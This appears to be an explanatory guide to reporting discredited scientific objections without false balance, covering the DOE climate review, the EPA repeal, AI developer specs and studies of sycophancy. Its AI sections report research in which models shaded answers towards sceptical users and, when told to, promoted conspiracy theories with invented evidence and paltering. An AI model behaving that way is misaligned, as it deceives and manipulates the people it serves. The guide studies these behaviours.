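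Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the reply looked like "exactly the kind of discussion" he had hoped for, but Curry complained in her blog post *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) of "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and professional societies. A department spokesperson told reporters that the department's researchers and staff at national laboratories had reviewed the document internally, according to Inside Climate News' *Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report ‘Fundamentally Incorrect’*.

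Reporting this as 85 scientists against five would be misleading, because the 85 worked together on one reply and their opinions aren't independent. Carbon Brief's total counts a trivial slip and a serious error equally. A specific mistake that readers can check for themselves is more useful to them than either number. For example, the review cites a 2020 paper by Piao and colleagues in its discussion of how extra CO2 helps plants grow, and notes that greening was visible even in the Arctic. A scientist quoted by Carbon Brief points out that the paper attributes Arctic greening mainly to warming.

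The National Academies did a separate assessment, paid for from their own endowments. Their committee considered published research and more than 200 public comments. In September 2025 it concluded that the evidence of current and future harm from human-caused greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute". That doesn't mean that scientists agree on the exact climate sensitivity or on how much the damage will cost.

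### Sorting the review's claims

A general verdict on the review would be unfair to some of its claims and too generous to others.

Christy and colleagues suggest that the sun's contribution to late twentieth-century warming "might be underestimated". This fails as a reason to doubt that people are the main cause of recent warming. Satellite measurements since 1978 show no lasting increase in sunlight, while the surface has kept warming. A brighter sun should also have warmed the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, but the stratosphere has cooled, as expected from greenhouse warming. Researchers can still argue about the sun's exact share.

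**Sea level.** The review says that American tide gauges, taken together, show "no obvious acceleration" in sea level rise. The review is right that sinking land explains much of the rise at some gauges. At Galveston, Texas, the sea rises 0.26 inches a year relative to the land, and 0.19 inches of that comes from the land sinking. But a long-term average can't show whether the rise has sped up. In 2023 Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues found that the sea along the south-eastern and Gulf coasts had risen more than 10 millimetres (0.4 inches) a year since 2010, faster than at any time in at least 120 years. So the claim fails for those coasts. It is unclear how much of that acceleration will last, because the same researchers found that natural variation could account for a large part of it. The claim about American gauges is also not evidence against faster rise worldwide, which the review itself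 reports as an IPCC finding.

**Sensitivity.** The review puts the lower end of the likely range near 1.8 °C instead of the IPCC's 2.5 °C. The lower end is still an open question, so a writer shouldn't call the review's figure debunked. But the review does overstate its case. It attributes the 1.8 °C figure to "evidence since AR6" (the IPCC's 2021 report), although the figure matches Lewis's estimate and other researchers dispute his analysis. It also says the IPCC gave only a 5% chance to a sensitivity below 2.3 °C. Three pages earlier, it correctly gives the IPCC's 90% range as 2.0 to 5.0 °C, which puts the 5% point at about 2.0 °C.

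The review adds that no limits on CO2 emissions are economically justifiable if sensitivity is below 2 °C. It cites two papers for this, and McKitrick co-wrote both. The conclusion also depends on how much people today should pay to protect people in the future, which climate measurements can't settle.

### Regulation and the courts

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. In 2025 the EPA drew on the Department of Energy's review when it proposed to withdraw the finding, and it repealed the finding on 12 February 2026.

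By then the EPA's case was mainly legal. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency now reads the Clean Air Act as giving it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, likewise reports that the EPA relied on legal arguments instead of challenging the science. The repeal is therefore almost no evidence about the climate, since the EPA could be right about the law even if greenhouse gases are dangerous.

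Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, and a coalition that included 24 states followed in March. The case has moved slowly. In August a guest writer on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that the appeals court in Washington still hadn't scheduled the main arguments. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported that on 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while young plaintiffs pursue their challenge. That order left the repeal in force but didn't decide whether it was lawful.

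The review has also faced a legal challenge. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, recalls that two environmental groups sued the department, arguing that it had set up the review group unlawfully, and that the lawsuit led to a suspension of the review group's work. By late September 2025 the department had apparently disbanded the review group, according to Rice (2025), in *Koonin providing clarity on climate?* A flaw in how the department appointed the review group would not make its claims about the sun or the sea less accurate.

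A news report should keep the legal dispute separate from the scientific one:

- Misleading: "The US government has found that greenhouse gases are not dangerous."
- Accurate: "The EPA has repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous, arguing mainly that the law doesn't let it regulate vehicles for this purpose. The evidence of danger has grown stronger since 2009."

### A model answer

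Suppose someone asks an AI system, "Are humans really causing climate change? I read that CO2 went up after the temperature did, and that scientists can't agree how much warming there'll be." The answer could read:

"Yes, humans are causing it. At the end of some ice ages, Antarctica began to warm before carbon dioxide rose, but the gas then added to the warming. Today the extra carbon dioxide comes from human activity, mostly burning fossil fuels. The climate has also changed naturally, but no known natural cause can explain the present warming. You're right that scientists are less certain how much warming to expect. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C in the long run. Some researchers argue for about 2 °C and others for nearly 5 °C, but even 2 °C would mean that our emissions are warming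 the planet."

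## How AI systems handle failed objections

The advice so far is for human writers, but AI systems now also answer questions about vaccines and the climate for very large numbers of people. Their developers publish rules for these answers, though training doesn't always make the systems follow them.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept some firmer rules, including one about answering questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because the person seems to want to hear it.

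Suppose a parent writes, "I don't trust the official story on vaccines. Do they cause autism?" The parent has revealed a belief but hasn't asked for an answer written from that point of view. Under OpenAI's rule, the AI should give the same conclusion it would give a parent who asks neutrally. If a student preparing for a debating exercise asks for the best case for a link, the AI can give a one-sided answer.

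An earlier revision, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for questions that assume a failed objection, such as "How far apart should I space vaccines to reduce the risk of autism?"

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. With failed objections, the difficult cases are mostly those that mix bad arguments with good questions. An example in which someone raises a bad argument about ice cores and a good question about climate sensitivity in the same message would be more useful than one about whether the Earth is flat.

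Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists "providing balanced perspectives on controversial topics" among the default behaviours of its AI model, Claude. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this default off, for example in a service for practising debates. Its effect on failed objections depends on what counts as controversial. The claim that vaccines cause autism is controversial among the public but hardly at all among researchers, so a model that used public disagreement as the test would present two sides when it should give a verdict.

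Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the related aim of treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. This suits questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon. It also allows for unequal conclusions, since a model can examine two factual claims equally carefully and find good evidence for only one.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

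### Pressures from training and testing

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement. Researchers call the result sycophancy, meaning that a model shades its answers towards what the user seems to want. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, cites earlier research in which training models to follow instructions could increase sycophancy and further training aimed at the problem partly reduced it. A sycophantic answer can accommodate a failed objection without agreeing outright, by treating it as one side of a debate.

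Sycophancy is different from flattery, so a model can stop praising people's questions and still give them false balance. On the day it revised the Model Spec, OpenAI changed GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Tests of political fairness can also reward false balance. Suppose a test gives a point to every answer that mentions an opposing view. That is reasonable if the question is whether to tax carbon, but if the question is whether humans are warming the planet, an answer earns the point by adding that some people doubt it, even if it doesn't explain that they are wrong.

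Someone therefore has to sort the questions into matters of opinion and matters of fact, and this is easy to get wrong. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far users can steer AI models, lists the statement that human activity is the primary cause of climate change under "opinion-based topics", with abortion, and not under factual topics, with gravity. The study didn't reward balance, but a developer who reused its list in a fairness test that did would be rewarding false balance on climate change.

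Tests of factual accuracy can push AI systems to be dismissive. If a test scores only whether the verdict is right, "No. There is no dispute about this" gets full marks. A careful explanation can't score higher, and each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake.

The text that models learn from may add to this. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that models mostly give mainstream answers to scientific questions because mainstream science dominates online writing about them. This usually makes the answers correct, but a model trained on official statements from March 2020 would probably have told people that COVID-19 wasn't airborne.

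### What happened when users voiced doubt

Cheon tested whether a sceptical user pushes models into false balance. Three small, publicly downloadable models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) produced 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Some questions were about an established fact, such as whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon varied the wording so that the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

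The main measure counted phrases that assert a scientific consensus, phrases that hedge, and phrases that present two sides. None of the models generally shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama's score for consensus phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's consensus score rose by 0.054, and its tone softened. Mistral's consensus score rose by only 0.002.

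Phrase counts can exaggerate a change in substance. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and picked the answer given to the sceptic as the firmer one 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

It also isn't clear that Llama's response is an improvement. The evidence for human-caused warming is the same whoever asks, so the verdict should be equally firm for everyone. But the explanation should change to address the doubt the user raised.

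There were two exceptions to the general pattern:

- When a strongly sceptical user stated a myth about the climate, Llama's consensus score rose by 0.133. When the myth was about vaccines, it fell by 0.050.
- In a separate test on climate change, the user became more sceptical over five turns and ended with an explicit conspiracy theory. The firmness of Llama's answers fell by only 0.09 points on average, but this concealed a drop of 0.38 on established facts and a rise of 0.50 on myths.

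Cheon considers the vaccine result the most important because a weak rebuttal could affect someone's health. But using fewer consensus phrases doesn't prove that the rebuttals got worse. For example, "Children who never had the MMR vaccine are diagnosed at the same age" refutes a common objection without mentioning what scientists think. An answer that replaced an appeal to experts with a reason like this would score lower on Cheon's measure but be more useful to the parent.

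Even if the exact numbers are unreliable, the five-turn result suggests that a model can keep correcting a user's myths while becoming vaguer about the facts that refute them. Anyone who tested it with one question, or looked only at the average, would miss this.

Cheon also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had sounded neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral's answers may therefore have stayed the same because the user's doubt had little effect on its internal activity. They did begin to change over five turns of pressure. A further experiment altered Llama's internal activity to see whether its answers changed, but the results were inconclusive.

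This is a preprint by one author, and the five-turn test used few questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than the ones most people use. Cheon leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Stated beliefs and explicit requests

Adas and colleagues tested some newer models with 160 prompts on ten topics. Each prompt began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that climate change is not primarily caused by human activity." Some then asked the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief, while others just asked a question. Every prompt asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, and the researchers gave each prompt to each model ten times.

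A model that ignored the user's wording would score about 50% in both columns of this table, because the prompts pushed equally often in each direction.

| Model | Followed a request to support or challenge the belief | Matched the user's belief when given no such request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
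| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |

In agreement with Cheon's main result, merely stating a belief made little difference to the answers, but asking the system to support or challenge the belief made a large difference, even on questions of fact. On climate change, 62.7% of answers followed the request.

Some of this compliance is less alarming than it looks. A model asked to challenge the belief that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees can answer "no" by citing triangles on curved surfaces. The prompts were also ambiguous. Someone who asks for evidence against a view and then for a yes or no may want either the model's own verdict or the answer that evidence would support.

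The results are also weak evidence about false balance, because a yes-or-no question leaves little room for it. Across topics and models, at most 11% of answers were noncommittal. A model could pass this test and still write three paragraphs on "both sides" when someone asks an open question. Developers have also released newer models since then, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026, according to Releasebot.

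### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Researchers have also used AI conversations to study refutation. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Many people had assumed that evidence could not change such believers' minds.

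Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, conclude from several follow-up studies that AI conversations persuade people mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence clearly. This fits the persuasion research in which giving more evidence was one of the few choices that reliably helped.

But people in a conversation can't easily check whether the evidence is true. Costello and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could argue for a conspiracy theory as well as against one. They asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against that theory. A later fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

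| Model | People | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o as released | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 818 | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no clear difference, since the released model followed its instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

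People also preferred the misleading model. In the experiment without safeguards, they rated the strength of its arguments for the theory at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other model's arguments against it. They found the misleading model more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model arguing against a theory had to challenge an idea that people found partly credible, whereas the other model affirmed it. A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would reward misleading answers.

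Refutation did have some advantages. In the same experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. After the misleading conversations, people had a second conversation that disclosed the deception and rebutted the model's false claims. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started, and the participant who had been 99% confident ended at 10%. Outside an experiment, though, people who have been misled seldom get an immediate correction of every false claim.

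A refutation can also change what people pass on to others. In a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, the share who said they would publicly post something in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the model argued against it. No model that argued for a theory raised that share by more than 8.8 points. The posts were mock posts, but the result suggests that refuting an objection may slow its spread more than promoting it speeds it up.

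### What an instruction to be accurate changed

The accuracy instruction required GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" whichever side it argued. The instruction reduced the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds and had no clear effect on the model's ability to refute theories.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. In the rest, the model promoted the theory but had only 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction.

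The share of false claims in the model's arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, according to another AI system that checked them. So the model still raised people's belief while saying mostly true things. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of the released model's misleading conversations raised belief by 11.5 points. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. A model can palter by selecting suggestive facts, leaving out context or putting two facts together so that they seem connected.

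A paragraph on genetically modified food can mislead readers through false balance even if every sentence in it is true. Instructing an AI system to state only true things is therefore not enough when it reports failed objections. It also needs an instruction about the overall impression, such as "leave the reader with an accurate idea of how strong the evidence is."

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

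| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of request. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but raised belief in the theory at least as much, which further suggests that persuasion doesn't require outright falsehoods.

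These experiments tested what models do when someone tells them to mislead, so the results don't show how often a model would mislead an ordinary user who asks about aircraft trails. The participants were also undecided, and firm believers or sceptics might respond differently.

### Fluent explanations of objections that haven't failed

Collins and colleagues showed that it takes little work to make a model explain the wrong answer well. They chose ten papers on each of two physics topics from viXra, an online archive of mostly non-mainstream science. They gave these to a customised version of GPT-5.1 and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the model didn't need retraining.

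One question was whether the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, can be expressed using the Madelung constant, which describes electric forces in crystals. The customised model answered that it could and described an "exact expression". Two physicists who read the full answer each gave it 0 out of 10 for correctness. They gave 7 and 8 to the ordinary GPT-5.1, which answered that there was no known relationship. Collins and colleagues saw no reason to think that a non-specialist would find the customised model's fluent, detailed answers unconvincing. They didn't test this, but the conspiracy experiments suggest that they are right.

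Finding a model's explanation convincing is weaker evidence that it is correct than it seems. Suppose a model is as likely to argue for a false theory as against one, and persuades people equally often either way. Then its success in persuading someone is no evidence that it was right, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Real models usually argue for the truth, so their answers are some evidence, but the reader's being convinced adds little to it.

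Fluent refutations can also miss the point. Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025), in *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rebut a tweet claiming that a COVID-19 vaccine could have been ready so quickly only if the virus was man-made. A simple prompt produced a reply about years of earlier research and new vaccine technology, which explains how a vaccine could be ready quickly even if the virus was not man-made. When a longer prompt also included instructions to discuss conspiracy theories and rushed approval, the reply still mentioned the earlier research but added that distrust "puts public health at risk", which has no bearing on where the virus came from. Dhanuka and colleagues found that naming the concerns generally improved the replies, although in this example it mostly just added material.

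The greatest risk is a good refutation of an objection that hasn't failed. A model with an instruction to refute will usually find something to say, as GPT-4o did for conspiracy theories. Whoever writes the prompt should therefore let the model judge the objection before asking it to explain what is wrong. In March 2020, "Explain why COVID-19 isn't airborne" would have invited a confident mistake. A better prompt would have been:

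"Some scientists think COVID-19 spreads through the air. Has anyone tested this? If they are wrong, say which step of their argument fails and how I could check it without relying on you. If nobody knows yet, say so."

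## Checking a finished answer

Writers are poor judges of their own answers because they know what they meant and can read it into sentences that don't convey it. An editor can avoid this problem by giving the answer to people who have seen nothing else.

### Tests an editor can run

1. Ask readers how many of 20 specialists would agree with the claim, as Koehler did with economists, and compare their average guess with the true share.
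2. Delete the verdict, and ask a reader which side the rest of the answer supports.
3. Show the objection to people who hold it, and ask whether they accept the wording.
4. Look for the reason each objection fails.
5. Delete each remaining sentence in turn, and ask whether a reader would believe or do anything differently without it.

The question about 20 specialists works only if a survey has measured the true share in the same group. An editor can learn little from one reader's guess. If guesses typically vary by about 4 either way, the average of 16 readers' guesses will typically be off by about 1. When an answer includes a percentage, readers can repeat it, so it helps to add another question that Koehler used. He asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much the experts agreed, and the effect of the quotes was clearer in those ratings.

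An editor can check an answer for false balance by deleting the verdict and reading what remains, because some readers will skip or distrust the verdict. For example, an answer might say, "Vaccines don't cause autism. Many parents noticed signs of autism soon after a vaccination. Health agencies disagree with them." Without the first sentence, this is false balance, because the answer gives no reason to believe the agencies over the parents. For this test, the editor should also delete words such as "wrongly" and "debunked", which can state a verdict inside another sentence.

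The editor should show the objection to people who hold it and ask them whether it says what they think, not whether it is convincing. They should see it without the rebuttal, since they may otherwise reject the wording because they dislike the reply. If the editor can't find anyone who holds the objection, the next best check is to compare the wording with what such people have written.

A reason for failing has to be something other than a person or agency who disagrees. "Regulators reject this" doesn't count.

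Writers often add sentences only to look thorough. For example, they cite a second dissenter who makes the same point as the first, raise an objection nobody asked about, or end by saying that more research is needed, which makes a settled question sound open.

### Three answers about genetically modified food

Suppose someone asks, "Is approved genetically modified food safe to eat?" Here is a falsely balanced answer:

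"Genetically modified food remains controversial. Many scientists say approved products are safe. Critics say these products could cause allergies or harm that takes years to appear. It's up to each consumer to decide."

A dismissive one:

"Yes, it's completely safe. Only people who don't understand science think otherwise."

And a sound one:

"Yes, approved genetically modified food is as safe to eat as other food. An added gene can cause allergies, as some people worry, so developers check for this before they sell a product. In the 1990s, a company dropped a soybean with a Brazil nut gene after tests showed it could harm people allergic to the nuts. Others worry about harm that takes years to appear. But North Americans have eaten these foods since the 1990s, and a 2016 National Academies review found no pattern of extra illness compared with western Europe, where people eat far less of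 them."

The scores in this table are invented for illustration. The true share, 88%, comes from the survey of AAAS members, so the question is about scientists in general.

| Test (invented scores) | Falsely balanced | Dismissive | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess of how many of 20 scientists call it safe (about 18 do) | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| Readers who can tell which side has the evidence without the verdict | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
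| Holders who accept the wording of the objection | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Objections with a reason for failing | 0 of 2 | None stated | 2 of 2 |
| Sentences that the editor could cut | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 7 |

The dismissive answer gets the best score on the 20-scientists question, although its lead of 1 over the sound answer could easily be chance. An editor who used only that test would have no reason to reject it. The falsely balanced answer scores as well as the sound one on wording because it states the objections fairly, but it never says that they fail. The editor shouldn't add the scores together, because polite wording could then make up for a missing verdict.

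The sentence about the soybean stays, though it might look like padding, because without it "developers check for it" is only an assurance. The soybean is an example of such a check catching a dangerous product.

### How reliably people can recognise false balance

Researchers who study news coverage have written coding schemes, sets of categories with instructions for sorting articles into them. Before trusting the results, they test intercoder reliability, the extent to which independent judges make the same coding decisions (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*).

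The simplest measure is the percentage of articles on which two coders agree, but this can look impressive by luck. If each coder labels 90% of articles "accurate" at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Most researchers therefore use a measure such as kappa:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If those two coders agreed on 90% of articles, their kappa would be only 0.44.

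The best-known coding scheme for false balance is Boykoff and Boykoff's. *Balance (Climate and Environment Coverage)*, an entry in a database of coding schemes, lists the scheme's 93% agreement between coders but no figure corrected for chance. We can roughly correct it using the shares of articles that Boykoff and Boykoff found in their four categories for the human contribution to warming. Coders guessing at random in those proportions would agree about 41% of the time, so 93% agreement would mean a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.88. That is high, if the 93% applies to these categories.

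*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar scheme to 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five English-speaking countries. Two people coded each article independently and agreed 89.6% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81.

Of the 2,662 articles that took a view on the causes of climate change, 150 (5.6%) were falsely balanced, and about 90% reflected the scientific consensus. McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket claims that false balance still dominates climate coverage. Their study is a good correction for anyone who quotes the 2004 study as if it described newspapers now, though it doesn't cover television or websites that never had a print edition.

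Their reliability figure is weaker evidence that false balance itself was coded consistently. The coders disagreed on 10.4% of 4,856 articles, or about 505, which is more than three times the number that ended up in the falsely balanced category. They could have agreed easily on the accurate and irrelevant articles but struggled with the falsely balanced ones. They also found sarcasm hard to classify, and usually went by an article's content instead of its tone.

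Other schemes show that agreement depends heavily on the question:

| News studied | What coders judged | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, five countries, 2011–2012 | How the article evaluated people who reject the consensus | 0.90 |
| Climate, same articles | Whether it supported or challenged human causes | 0.75 |
| Unproven COVID-19 treatments, US | Its theme and how it portrayed the evidence | 0.71 (median) |
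| COVID-19 treatments, same study | Which sources of authority it used, at the first attempt | 0.17 (median) |
| Health, Italy | Whether the story was balanced | 0.51 |

These studies used different formulas, so small gaps between the figures mean little. The climate figures come from Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond false balance*. Their six coders failed the first reliability test, so the researchers simplified the instructions and trained the coders for three more weeks before a second test on new articles gave the results in the table. *Descriptions of Scientific Evidence and Uncertainty of Unproven COVID-19 Therapies*, the source of the figures on COVID-19 treatments, clarified its definitions in response to the 0.17, including what counted as evidence. In the Italian study, *The Unbearable Lightness of Health Science Reporting*, the three coders agreed least on the question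 about balance and had to settle their differences by discussion.

Trained people can recognise false balance fairly consistently, but an editor who just asks two colleagues "Is this balanced?" should expect them to disagree often. Narrower questions are safer. *Balanced Reporting and Boomerang Effect*, a study of Croatian vaccine news, asked coders to rate from 1 to 5 how much scientific disagreement an article implied. Thomas and colleagues recorded corrections and counterpoints separately.

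### What the scores miss

A count of words or quotations is a poor substitute for readers because it doesn't measure meaning. About 90 of the 104 words in the sound answer on genetically modified food concern the objections, compared with 14 of 34 in the falsely balanced one. An editor who judged by the share of words would reject the better answer. McAllister and colleagues avoided this problem by defining balance as roughly equal attention and emphasis, which doesn't have to mean equal space.

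Counting quotations can be just as misleading, because it can flag articles that criticise the people they quote and miss articles that favour people without quoting them. Of the 173 articles that Brüggemann and Engesser found mentioned or quoted people who reject the climate consensus, 69% evaluated them negatively. One *Guardian* blog post explained that the British politician Peter Lilley was one of three members of parliament to vote against a climate bill that 600 had supported, then quoted him calling himself "the token denialist". Only 11 of the study's 936 articles presented such people favourably, and nearly three-quarters of those 11 didn't quote them, so a count of quotations would have missed most of the favourable articles.

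A scale with few steps can hide small changes. Cheon's AI judge scored false balance from 0 to 3, and nearly every answer scored close to 0 however sceptical the user sounded. An editor can instead compare two drafts side by side and ask which one makes the claim sound better supported. The broader question of which draft is better overall brings in matters of taste. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed only 71.4% of the time (a kappa of about 0.41).

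Editors who use an AI system to evaluate answers have to check its scores too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with labels the author had assigned without seeing them. In the first sample, the two agreed on 28 of 30 parts, a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved an answer with an extra claim attached, so the author added a category for that. In the next sample, they agreed on only 18 of 30, and kappa fell to 0.45. Of the twelve disagreements, five were the author's mistakes, three were added claims the judge had plainly missed, and four were borderline. The paper concludes that agreement measured under one set of instructions is no evidence of agreement under the next. An editor therefore can't assume that an AI judge that is good at spotting a missing reason can also spot padding.

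An AI judge can also make coarse judgments well but miss finer distinctions that people notice. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports replacing an AI annotator with a person because the AI applied a five-level scale systematically differently. Agreement with the other human annotator then rose on the five-level scale but fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on a simpler yes-or-no version.

Bad criteria can mislead any evaluator. In *RubricBench* (2026), an AI evaluator judging pairs of answers was right 83.0% of the time with scoring criteria written by people, but only 54.0% with criteria written by an AI model, barely better than chance. Human evaluators also did worse with the AI-written criteria. If an AI system writes both an answer and the criteria for judging it, the criteria are likely to omit whatever the answer overlooked.

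The most serious gap in these tests is that an answer can pass them all and still be wrong, because they check only whether it conveys the writer's judgment of the objection. In March 2020, a skilful writer could have mistakenly argued that COVID-19 wasn't airborne, stated the opposing view in words its supporters accepted and given a reason for rejecting it. Readers might even have guessed correctly how many infection-control specialists agreed with the writer.

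A second opinion helps only if the evaluator is unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose an evaluator approves 95% of correct answers. If it also approves 20% of wrong ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of almost 5 in favour of the answer. If it learned from the same sources as the writer and approves 90% of wrong ones, the ratio is about 1.06, so its approval is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. This is a particular risk when an AI model checks its own work or that of a closely related model.

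The editor can give the evaluator the objection before the answer. The evaluator then decides whether the objection has failed, and names the evidence that would settle it, without knowing what the writer concluded. If the evaluator and the writer disagree, someone needs to go back to the evidence before the editing continues.
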